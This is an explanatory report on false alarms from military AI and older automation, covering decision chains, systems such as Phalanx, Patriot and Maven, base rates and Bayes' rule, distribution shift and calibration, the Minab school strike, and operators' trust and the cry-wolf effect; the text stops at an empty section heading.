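# False alarms from military AI systems already in use: response, override and correction

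## Military decision chains, warnings and commitment to a system

Armed forces have relied on machines to warn them of attack since the first radar networks of the 1930s. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, identify objects and propose targets. These systems sometimes report a threat or valid target where there is none, which is called a false alarm. For example, air-defence software may label an airliner a missile, a satellite may register sunlight on cloud as a launch, or a list of enemy vehicles may include a farmer's lorry. The opposite error, called a miss, is a failure to report a real threat or target.

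A false alarm does damage only if a person or weapon acts on it. Before a force uses or withholds its weapons, a warning passes through a series of people and systems called a decision chain. Much of the best-documented evidence about these chains comes from older automation, which follows rules written by engineers, rather than from AI, which derives its rules from examples. The older cases are not AI failures, but they are still useful because the people in them faced much the same problem of responding quickly to a machine's report without being able to see what it had reported.

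### From sensor to action

Suppose the radar at a naval base on a busy coast picks up a small object flying low towards the harbour. Nobody at the base knows that it is a light aircraft whose transponder, the radio that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, has failed.

The radar supplies echoes, which give position, speed and rough size. It makes no decisions, but anything it misses is lost to every later stage of the chain. Software joins the echoes into a track, compares the track with known patterns, and attaches a label and a score, such as "cruise missile, 87 out of 100". It also uses a threshold that somebody set months earlier to determine whether anything appears on a screen.

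The operator, who works the system and sees its alarms first, receives a symbol with the label and perhaps the score. An operator can accept the alarm, look at the underlying echoes, try the radio or refer the matter to a superior, but usually needs standing permission to open fire. The commander receives less information, often a single spoken sentence such as "inbound missile, two minutes", but has much wider authority. A commander may raise readiness, open fire, hold fire or demand independent confirmation, meaning a second check that uses different sensors, data and software. At the end of the chain, a weapon crew receives an order and a target. Even then, somebody may be able to override the system, that is, stop, reverse or disregard what it has recommended or started.

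The person best placed to notice that the echo is rather slow for a missile therefore has the least power to act on it, while the person with the authority to act hears mainly the conclusion and little of the evidence.

Soldiers and engineers often use "escalation" to mean referring a problem to a superior. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, for example, requires officials who receive a disputed refusal to share data to settle it or "escalate to the Deputy Secretary" (Department of War, 2026). Students of conflict use the word for a conflict that gets worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways use it this way in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, when they warn that software may recommend escalatory courses of action. Referring a problem to a sceptical general may even keep a crisis from escalating in this second sense. From here on, "escalation"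 means only a worsening conflict, and operators who refer an alarm to a higher authority "pass it upward".

### Three kinds of system

Automated air defence leaves people the least time to check an alarm. Since 1980 the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a person normally controls the gun, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Navy crews have used the Phalanx in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. It is older automation, as was the Patriot, the US Army's longer-range missile system, when its batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. In these systems the alarm and the weapon are parts of the same machine, so a false alarm can lead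 to a shot within seconds.

Missile early warning systems use satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to detect objects in flight. They have no weapon attached and instead report to national leaders, who may have minutes to decide what a report means. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes warning from interpretation. Machines can greatly speed up the detection of a launch or a troop movement, but judging the other side's intentions is harder to speed up. In 1983 Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995 Russian leaders had to judge whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Neither case involved AI, and in both, people had some time to ask what the signal meant before responding. The commentary raises the concern that faster warning will shorten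 that time.

The newest kind is the decision-support system, software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to label drone imagery. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes and outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven put its output at up to 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army headquarters reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person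 cell from the earlier Iraq war. These figures measure different things, the software's maximum output and the staffing of one headquarters. But if 20 people did have to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour and divided the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

Some of this software now includes large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which read and write text. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude in early 2026. A false alarm from a language model can be a fluent sentence in an intelligence summary, with no sign that it is doubtful, rather than a blip or a box on an image. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, whom Desmarais quotes in *AI on the battlefield*, doubts that models so prone to error belong in any military setting. Giorgos Verdi of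 the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks that in the operations in Venezuela and Iran the models did more mundane work, such as collecting and analysing satellite images, which people then interpreted.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of how much such software can shape a decision. Analysts ask it for targets, and it combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for aircraft already in the area. The new option has a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People decide at every step, but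 if the building was never a military target, the later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake, because by then people are discussing how to strike it, using figures from the system that proposed it.

By late 2026 software of this kind is ordinary equipment in the US forces. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered an "AI-first" force in the strategy memorandum already quoted. He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", one of them for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) in battle management and decision support. He also asked for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release, and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In March the deputy secretary directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable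 long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior research official telling a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. At the same conference the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. The Marine Corps widened its licence from 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026), and the Coast Guard has put Maven in its modernisation plan (Harper, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO acquired a version in 2025. None of these figures measures the share of reported targets that were false.

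### Where the person stands

People can approve each action ("in the loop"), supervise the system with a power of veto ("on the loop"), or have no role once it is running ("out of the loop"). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, has more exact terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Operators can switch a single weapon, such as the Phalanx, between these arrangements.

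The important difference between systems during a false alarm is what happens if the operator does nothing. A system that needs approval will not fire if the operator is distracted or undecided, whereas one that the operator can only veto will. If nobody is present, the decision to fire depends entirely on an earlier human judgement about a place and a class of targets, not about the particular echo the system has detected.

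Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, wants to drop the loop language altogether. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop, and a commander can satisfy that by authorising a weapon beforehand. One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. A commander has authorised force, a pilot has fired, and both are accountable. This seems right as an account of responsibility, but it helps less with false alarms, because the missile's mistake would come after the last human judgement.

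A person's presence does not guarantee much either. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn sees a greater danger in people relying too heavily on the machine, even when the evidence contradicts it. The same problem is harder to see with decision-support software. A person always gives at least formal approval, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already shaped the options by then. The 2023 directive does not cover such software because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

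American policy is changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans could then veto actions but would no longer have to approve them first. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is describing future systems. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and includes new material on civilian harm, approved weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg does not attribute the strike to AI. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

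### Why fewer misses usually mean more false alarms

Suppose the radar at the naval base tracks 1,000 harmless objects and 10 real missiles in one very bad year. The software raises an alarm at any score of 80 or more, and it reports 7 of the missiles and 10 of the harmless objects. The staff decide that three missed missiles are too many, so they lower the threshold to 60. The software then reports 9 of the missiles and 60 of the harmless objects.

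| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| False alarms | 10 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
| True alarms among all alarms | 7 of 17 | 9 of 69 |

The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the system reports as threats, has risen from 1 to 6 per cent. The predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, has fallen from about 41 to 13 per cent. The base rate, the share of all examined cases that are real threats, has stayed at about 1 per cent.

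The staff could not have reduced one type of error without increasing the other by moving the threshold, because some light aircraft score higher than some missiles and a new threshold does not change the scores. To reduce both false alarms and missed missiles, the base would need scores that separate aircraft from missiles better, using a sharper radar, longer observation or a second source of information. The aircraft with the broken transponder scored 87, so it sets off the alarm at either setting. A threshold of 90 would have prevented that alarm, but the system would probably have missed more missiles.

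The directive accepts this kind of trade-off. It defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The definition gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Three levels of commitment

Commitment is dependence on a system or on its output, and it can take hold of a person, a force or an organisation.

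In a military decision chain, commitment to the system begins when the operator accepts the alarm. Nothing outside the control room has changed yet, and the operator could undo the commitment just by reconsidering. But the operator now interprets new evidence on the assumption that the alarm is correct. For example, the operator now explains a low speed, which might have suggested a light aircraft, as a missile flying slowly to save fuel.

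The commander then sends up two fighters and orders the ships out of harbour. A neighbouring state sees the movement on its own radar and raises its readiness. If the pilots now report a light aircraft, the false alarm is over, but the neighbour must still be persuaded that the ships sailed by mistake. An RSIS commentary describes how reasonable precautions can feed a crisis in this way, until leaders are reacting to responses they themselves provoked. Leaders often need less confidence to take a precaution than to say what a warning means. The commentary proposes asking beforehand whether others can see the response, whether it could be reversed in light of later information, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options too early.

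The organisation's own commitment forms much more slowly. By the time of the incident, the base has used the software for three years. It has closed the room where sailors plotted tracks by hand, rewritten its procedures around the score, and signed a long contract with the supplier, the company that builds, hosts or maintains the system. Investigators find that the software mislabels almost any slow, low aircraft without a transponder, and they would like to switch it off. The fallback, the way of working that remains when a system is restricted or switched off, is written down in a binder, but few of the current watch have practised it. The base therefore keeps the software on and tapes a note about light aircraft to the screen.

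The operators in this story may by now distrust every alarm, but the base would still depend on the system. Maven is already bringing changes that produce this kind of dependence. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. The military may still be able to return to the older methods, depending on whether anyone has kept the old systems running and the staff in practice.

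## How false alarms arise and how much one alarm proves

The software at the naval base gave a light aircraft a score of 87, which is higher than it gives some real missiles. Scores for real and false targets overlap like this in almost every detector. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In its simplified example, any reading between 10 and 40 can come from a healthy eye or a diseased one.

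Signal detection theory describes a detector by its false-alarm rate and its hit rate, which is the share of real threats it reports. Both rates depend on the threshold. At the naval base, the threshold of 80 gave a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, while the threshold of 60 gave a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent.

Plotting a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, while a sharper sensor or better software raises the curve. A hit rate quoted alone is close to meaningless, since a detector that raises an alarm at every object has a hit rate of 100 per cent. Even the two rates together can mislead. If one supplier offers a hit rate of 70 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent,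 and another offers 90 and 6 per cent, the two products may be equally good at telling threats from harmless objects and differ only in their thresholds.

### From an alarm to a probability

A commander who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is a missile. The hit rate is instead the probability of an alarm when there is a missile, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is none.

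Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among all the objects examined, a share bh are threats that set off an alarm, and a share (1 − b)f are harmless objects that also set one off. The predictive value is the first share divided by the total:

predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a system examines 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. On average it will raise 9.9 true alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are true. An operator who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate", and so takes each alarm as 99 per cent certain, overestimates the chance that an alarm is true by a factor of eleven.

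The alarm is still strong evidence. Before it, the odds that a given track was hostile were 1 to 999. A hostile track is 99 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm (99 per cent against 1 per cent). Multiplying the odds by this figure, the likelihood ratio, gives 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. The alarm therefore makes it about 90 times more probable that the track is hostile, raising the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

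Small changes to the example show which of the three quantities matters most.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9.0% |
| System detects every hostile track | 10 | 99.9 | 9.1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks are hostile | 990 | 90 | 92% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the probability that an alarm is true, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises it a great deal. The largest increase, in the last row, occurs with the same system when real threats are more common. The same alarm is probably false on a quiet day and probably true during a heavy raid. Because predictive value depends on how common real threats are as well as on the system, a contract cannot guarantee it.

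Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low predictive value, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about intrusion alarms in computer security. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

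The Patriot batteries used in Iraq in 2003, which relied on older automation rather than AI, were an extreme case of this problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million fault could be expected to occur. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The board thought the batteries' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which most of what a battery detects might really be hostile. Over Iraq, however, friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

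### When to act on an alarm

A 9 per cent chance of attack may be enough reason to act. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The refusal is rational if fraud would cost the bank enough.

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_f the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_f. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pC_m. Acting is the cheaper choice when

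p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

For example, a ship's captain might respond to an alarm by ordering the crew to shelter and close the watertight doors. If the alarm is false, the ship loses a few minutes' work, which counts as 1 unit. If it is true, the order averts damage worth 50 units. The captain should give the order whenever p, the probability that the alarm is true, exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. An alarm with a predictive value of 9 per cent is well above that threshold.

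Firing requires a higher probability of a real threat than closing the doors does. Suppose the track is either an airliner with 150 people aboard or a missile that would kill 50 sailors, and the captain counts only lives. The threshold for firing is then a 150/200, or 75 per cent, probability that the track is a missile. The same alarm leaves the probability far below that, so the captain should close the doors but hold fire. Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three probability thresholds when the possible actions differ in severity, which a display with a single red symbol for "threat" doesn't allow.

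C_m must be the loss that the action would avert, which may be less than the loss that the attack would cause. If the ship's interceptor hits only half the time, firing saves 25 sailors on average, not 50, and the threshold rises to 150/175, or 86 per cent. The crew must therefore be more certain that an alarm is real before firing a less reliable weapon, though a frightened crew might reason the opposite way.

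Designers can also use the rule to work out how strong the evidence must be before a system recommends an action. The required likelihood ratio is the number of harmless objects per threat, multiplied by C_f/C_m. With 999 harmless tracks for every hostile one, closing the doors requires a ratio of about 20 and firing requires about 3,000. The alarm in the example has a ratio of 99, which is enough to close the doors but not to fire. Both requirements change with the base rate, so a threshold chosen for wartime will be too lenient in peacetime, when hostile tracks are rarer.

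The rule compares acting now with never acting, although a captain can often wait thirty seconds, see whether the track turns, or ask for independent confirmation. It also treats the consequences as fixed, but a neighbouring state may see the precaution and respond, which would make C_f much larger than a few minutes' work. The rule leaves out the law as well. American targeting doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, and a favourable ratio does not release them from that duty. The rule is of little help for nuclear warning, because the answer depends on the relative harm of two catastrophes, which nobody knows how to measure.

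Above all, the rule needs a value for p. A score of 87 on a screen may not be that value, even though it looks like one.

### How AI systems come to be wrong

Overlapping scores produce false alarms even when a system works as intended. AI systems also make errors because the world no longer matches the examples they were trained on or the records they rely on.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, measured its effect on software that detects landmines in photographs. They trained 35 versions on images of inert or replica mines lying on grass and gravel in Italy, then tested them on images from the United States, which differed in viewpoint, terrain and the appearance of the mines. Every version was less accurate on the American images. For the version with the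 best overall score on the Italian images, predictive value fell from 92 to 46 per cent and hit rate from 85 to 40 per cent. Part of the fall in predictive value could reflect a different frequency of mines in the two sets of images, but that would not explain the similarly steep fall in hit rate.

Some models' performance fell much more than others'. A slower and larger model kept a predictive value of 88 per cent and a hit rate of 68 per cent. Another raised hardly any false alarms on the American images but missed almost two thirds of the real mines. A buyer who looked only at the Italian results would have chosen badly, and a force that expected a failing model to raise many false alarms might have taken a long time to notice the failure.

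Results with military vehicles are similar. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model on vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It classified 81 per cent correctly in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, and they attribute the variation to video quality. They had not trained the model for this task and used only 289 images, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best military software performs. But an average over the three videos would mislead somebody relying on the model's results for the third.

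Engineers can install a second program to watch for distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that evaluations of these monitors tend to consider only their accuracy and overlook how long they take to reach a decision. A crew with two minutes to respond couldn't use a monitor that needs an hour of images, though a maintenance team could.

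An identification can also be correct at first and become false later. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit the school in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. The building had been inside the perimeter of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The record listing it as a military site may therefore have been correct when it was written. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports, from anonymous sources familiar with an unpublished inquiry, that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 using a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. It adds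 that others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

On present evidence, this was a failure of people and old record-keeping, not of AI recognition. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some staff at the responsible command expected the AI system Maven to catch old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not, though there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that much of the intelligence for the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts had refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order is understandable, since a launcher can move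 overnight, but a fixed building can change its use, and updating its coordinates would not reveal the change.

Language models can make a kind of error that radar software does not. They write by predicting what text is likely to come next, so they can add plausible details that appear in no source. A model asked to summarise ten reports about a village might mention a rocket launcher that appears in none of them. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry about demonstrations in which one assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to vehicles. They argue that operators are likely to use such a tool for tasks that nobody has tested. Sound public measurements of how often military language tools invent a threat are hard to find, partly because of secrecy and partly because the rate is hard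 to define. A false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a system reports as threats. When users can ask anything, somebody must first define a set of questions to which the right answer is "no threat", then count the failures on that set.

An enemy can cause false alarms on purpose by using decoys, which can lead the defender to waste weapons or hit the wrong thing. Smoke and camouflage mostly cause misses. Here too, good public measurements on systems in service are scarce, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. If 100 decoys were added to the 10,000 tracks above and 90 of them set off the alarm, the predictive value would drop from 9 to about 5 per cent, even though the software would handle ordinary traffic as well as before. Arthur Holland Michel, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes conflict environments as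 "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and always more varied than the data used to build and verify a system. Of these conditions, the presence of an adversary does the most to make test results unreliable, because a false-alarm rate from a test assumes that harmless objects turn up without regard to the detector's weaknesses, whereas an opponent who has studied the detector will choose objects that fool it.

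All these errors can leave the score on the screen unchanged. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. It warns that this match often breaks in new conditions, and that the size of the error may vary by region or class of object. In the landmine test, Lekhak and colleagues chose each model's threshold on familiar images and kept it for the American ones. When the model that did best on the Italian images gave a detection above its threshold, it was right about nine times in ten in Italy but less than half the time in the United States. Language models have a similar weakness. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that brought a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy on unfamiliar sets of questions, but a gap remained.

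A calibrated score can mislead when the base rate differs from the one it was calibrated on. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on a set of images, half of which show a missile launcher, and 90 per cent of its detections with a score of 90 are correct. The score raises the odds from even to 9 to 1, so it has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a district where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, assuming that only the base rate has changed. The correction takes one line of code, but it requires an estimate of how common launchers are in the district, which is often what the force bought the system to find out.

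### Why the false-alarm rate in the field is often unknown

The calculations above assume that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are known, but for a military system in service, both may be little better than guesses.

Real attacks are rare, which mainly makes it hard to estimate a system's hit rate, the share of real attacks it responds to correctly. The Patriot units in Iraq engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas. If the cases were independent, a system with a true rate of only 72 per cent would still engage all nine one time in twenty. Harmless objects are far more common, so peacetime operation can reveal the false-alarm rate, but only for peacetime. That rate may not hold in a crisis, when aircraft change their routes and turn off their transponders, and both sides jam radars. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, regards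 the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a central difficulty for nuclear uses of AI, since so little data from nuclear crises exists.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low also requires a very large test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent harmless cases without a single false alarm. Repeated pictures of the same car park are not independent cases. Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model on every image a camera might produce, so any test covers a finite sample.

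Testers can make the predictive value look better by including too many threats in the test set. If half the test cases are hostile, the system from the earlier example has a predictive value of 99 per cent, against 9 per cent in the field. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns security researchers about this problem and recommends reporting false alarms in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see how much work the false alarms create. In criminal justice, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) observes that the major studies of tools for predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial typically summarise the whole ROC curve and rarely report the predictive value at the threshold actually used.

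An exercise may reveal a fault without showing how common it is. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the Patriot system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000, three years before the Iraq war. That was a good reason to investigate, but two events in one exercise are a poor basis for estimating a rate in war. During the war, two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 sorties. If the batteries made two million observations of friendly aircraft, that is one per million observations. Neither figure is the false-alarm rate, because both leave out every false alarm on which nobody fired.

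Those alarms that nobody fired on are the hardest part of the problem. To count false alarms, somebody has to establish what each object really was. Swets and colleagues show that establishing the truth can be difficult even in medicine. Surgeons and pathologists mostly examine patients who tested positive, so doctors often have to infer that the others were healthy because they went years without symptoms. This is harder for a military force, because a strike may destroy the evidence and a track that fades from the radar may leave none. Even though the Patriot shootdowns were formally investigated, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine their exact causes.

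The labels used to score a system can also be wrong. Lekhak and colleagues found that an earlier release of their landmine images had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American set. Correcting that mistake raised the average score of one family of models by about 25 percentage points. Swets and colleagues warn against using a system's own output to settle doubtful cases, because the output is then checked against itself.

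Suppose a headquarters reviews 100 alarms, confirms 10 as true and 20 as false, and never resolves the other 70. The predictive value, or share of alarms that are true, could be anything from 10 to 80 per cent. An officer who drops the unresolved cases will report 33 per cent, which is right only if the unresolved alarms are true about as often as the resolved ones.

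## Why operators believe false alarms or dismiss true ones

The operators at the naval base know no more about their system's predictive value than anyone else does. But they remember past alarms, including some false ones that sent people running, and many watches on which nothing happened. They form habits from that experience, and when the next symbol appears, they may have time to do little more than follow those habits.

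### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in silence

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm as if the threat were real. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance, in the narrow sense used in this field, as the tendency to accept the lack of an alarm as a true picture of the world. Both terms describe behaviour that an observer can count, whatever its cause. An operator may obey an alarm out of trust, out of fear, or because the rules require it.

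A sensible operator may comply little with a system's alarms and still rely heavily on its silence. When the staff at the base lowered the threshold from 80 to 60, the share of alarms that were true fell from 7 of 17 to 9 of 69. The share of missiles among objects that set off no alarm also fell, from 3 of 993 to 1 of 941. The operators should therefore have doubted alarms more and worried less about objects that set off no alarm, which is hard for anyone who thinks of trust in the system as a single quantity.

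False alarms mostly reduce compliance, because operators discover them after the system has sounded. Misses mostly reduce reliance. Either kind of error can affect both, though. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that an operator who can see the raw data may respond to frequent false alarms by checking it continuously, in which case the system saves little work. In peacetime, operators see many alarms that turn out to be light aircraft, but they learn of a miss only if something hostile was there and later revealed itself, so they may go for years without a reason to doubt the system when it is silent.

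Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated system. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Believing a false alarm is an error of commission. Dismissing a true alarm is algorithm aversion if the operator should have trusted the system over their own judgement, but it can also be a reasonable response to a system that is usually wrong.

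### The cry-wolf effect

Designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators lose trust and begin to respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Some of this is sensible. If 9 per cent of alarms are true, an operator who dismisses every one will be right ten times in eleven. But whether an alarm justifies a response depends on the action. In the earlier example, closing the ship's watertight doors was worthwhile at any probability above about 2 per cent, while firing required 75 per cent. At 9 per cent, the operator should therefore close the doors and hold fire, but one who has learned to ignore the alarm altogether will leave the doors open.

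Knocton and colleagues tested the effects of changing the false-alarm rate and of telling the operator about the change. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images using a simulated recognition system whose errors the researchers had set in advance. In one block of trials, the system raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the mine-free images and missed 22 per cent of the mines. In another, those rates were 24 per cent and 10 per cent. Its accuracy was 83 per cent in both blocks, so only its threshold had changed.

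Participants who did not know the false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Participants who knew the rate behaved much the same in both blocks of trials and trusted the system more. Telling operators about a system's false alarms evidently need not reduce their trust in it. However, even this short briefing was easy to misread, because it gave the false-alarm rate as 24 per cent of trials when that figure applied only to the half without mines. The rate across all trials was 12 per cent.

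The experiment was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect. Half the images contained mines, so the system's predictive value was high, at 87 per cent in one block and 79 per cent in the other. Knocton and colleagues note that operators comply less as predictive value falls, but none of their participants used a system whose alarms were mostly false.

Studies of drivers disagree about how false alarms affect compliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers complied less as false alarms increased, while others had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.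 The cry-wolf effect is real, but the false-alarm rate alone does not predict its size.

How obvious an error is also affects trust. Knocton and colleagues explain that false alarms damage trust more than misses do because people notice them more, and that a user who notices an obvious mistake may decide to do the job by hand. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite evidence that distrust grows after a failure even when a system is normally very reliable. Software that labels a parked bus as a tank may therefore lose more trust than software that confuses two kinds of lorry, although a person is more likely to miss the second mistake.

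Better software raises fewer false alarms, but operators are more likely to believe each one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system's false alarms fall from 100 a month to 10, while the share that operators accept without checking rises from 5 to 30 per cent. The number accepted without checking falls only from 5 to 3, a much smaller improvement than the tenfold cut in false alarms. If the share had risen above 50 per cent, operators would have accepted more false alarms than before.

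### Experiments with military targets

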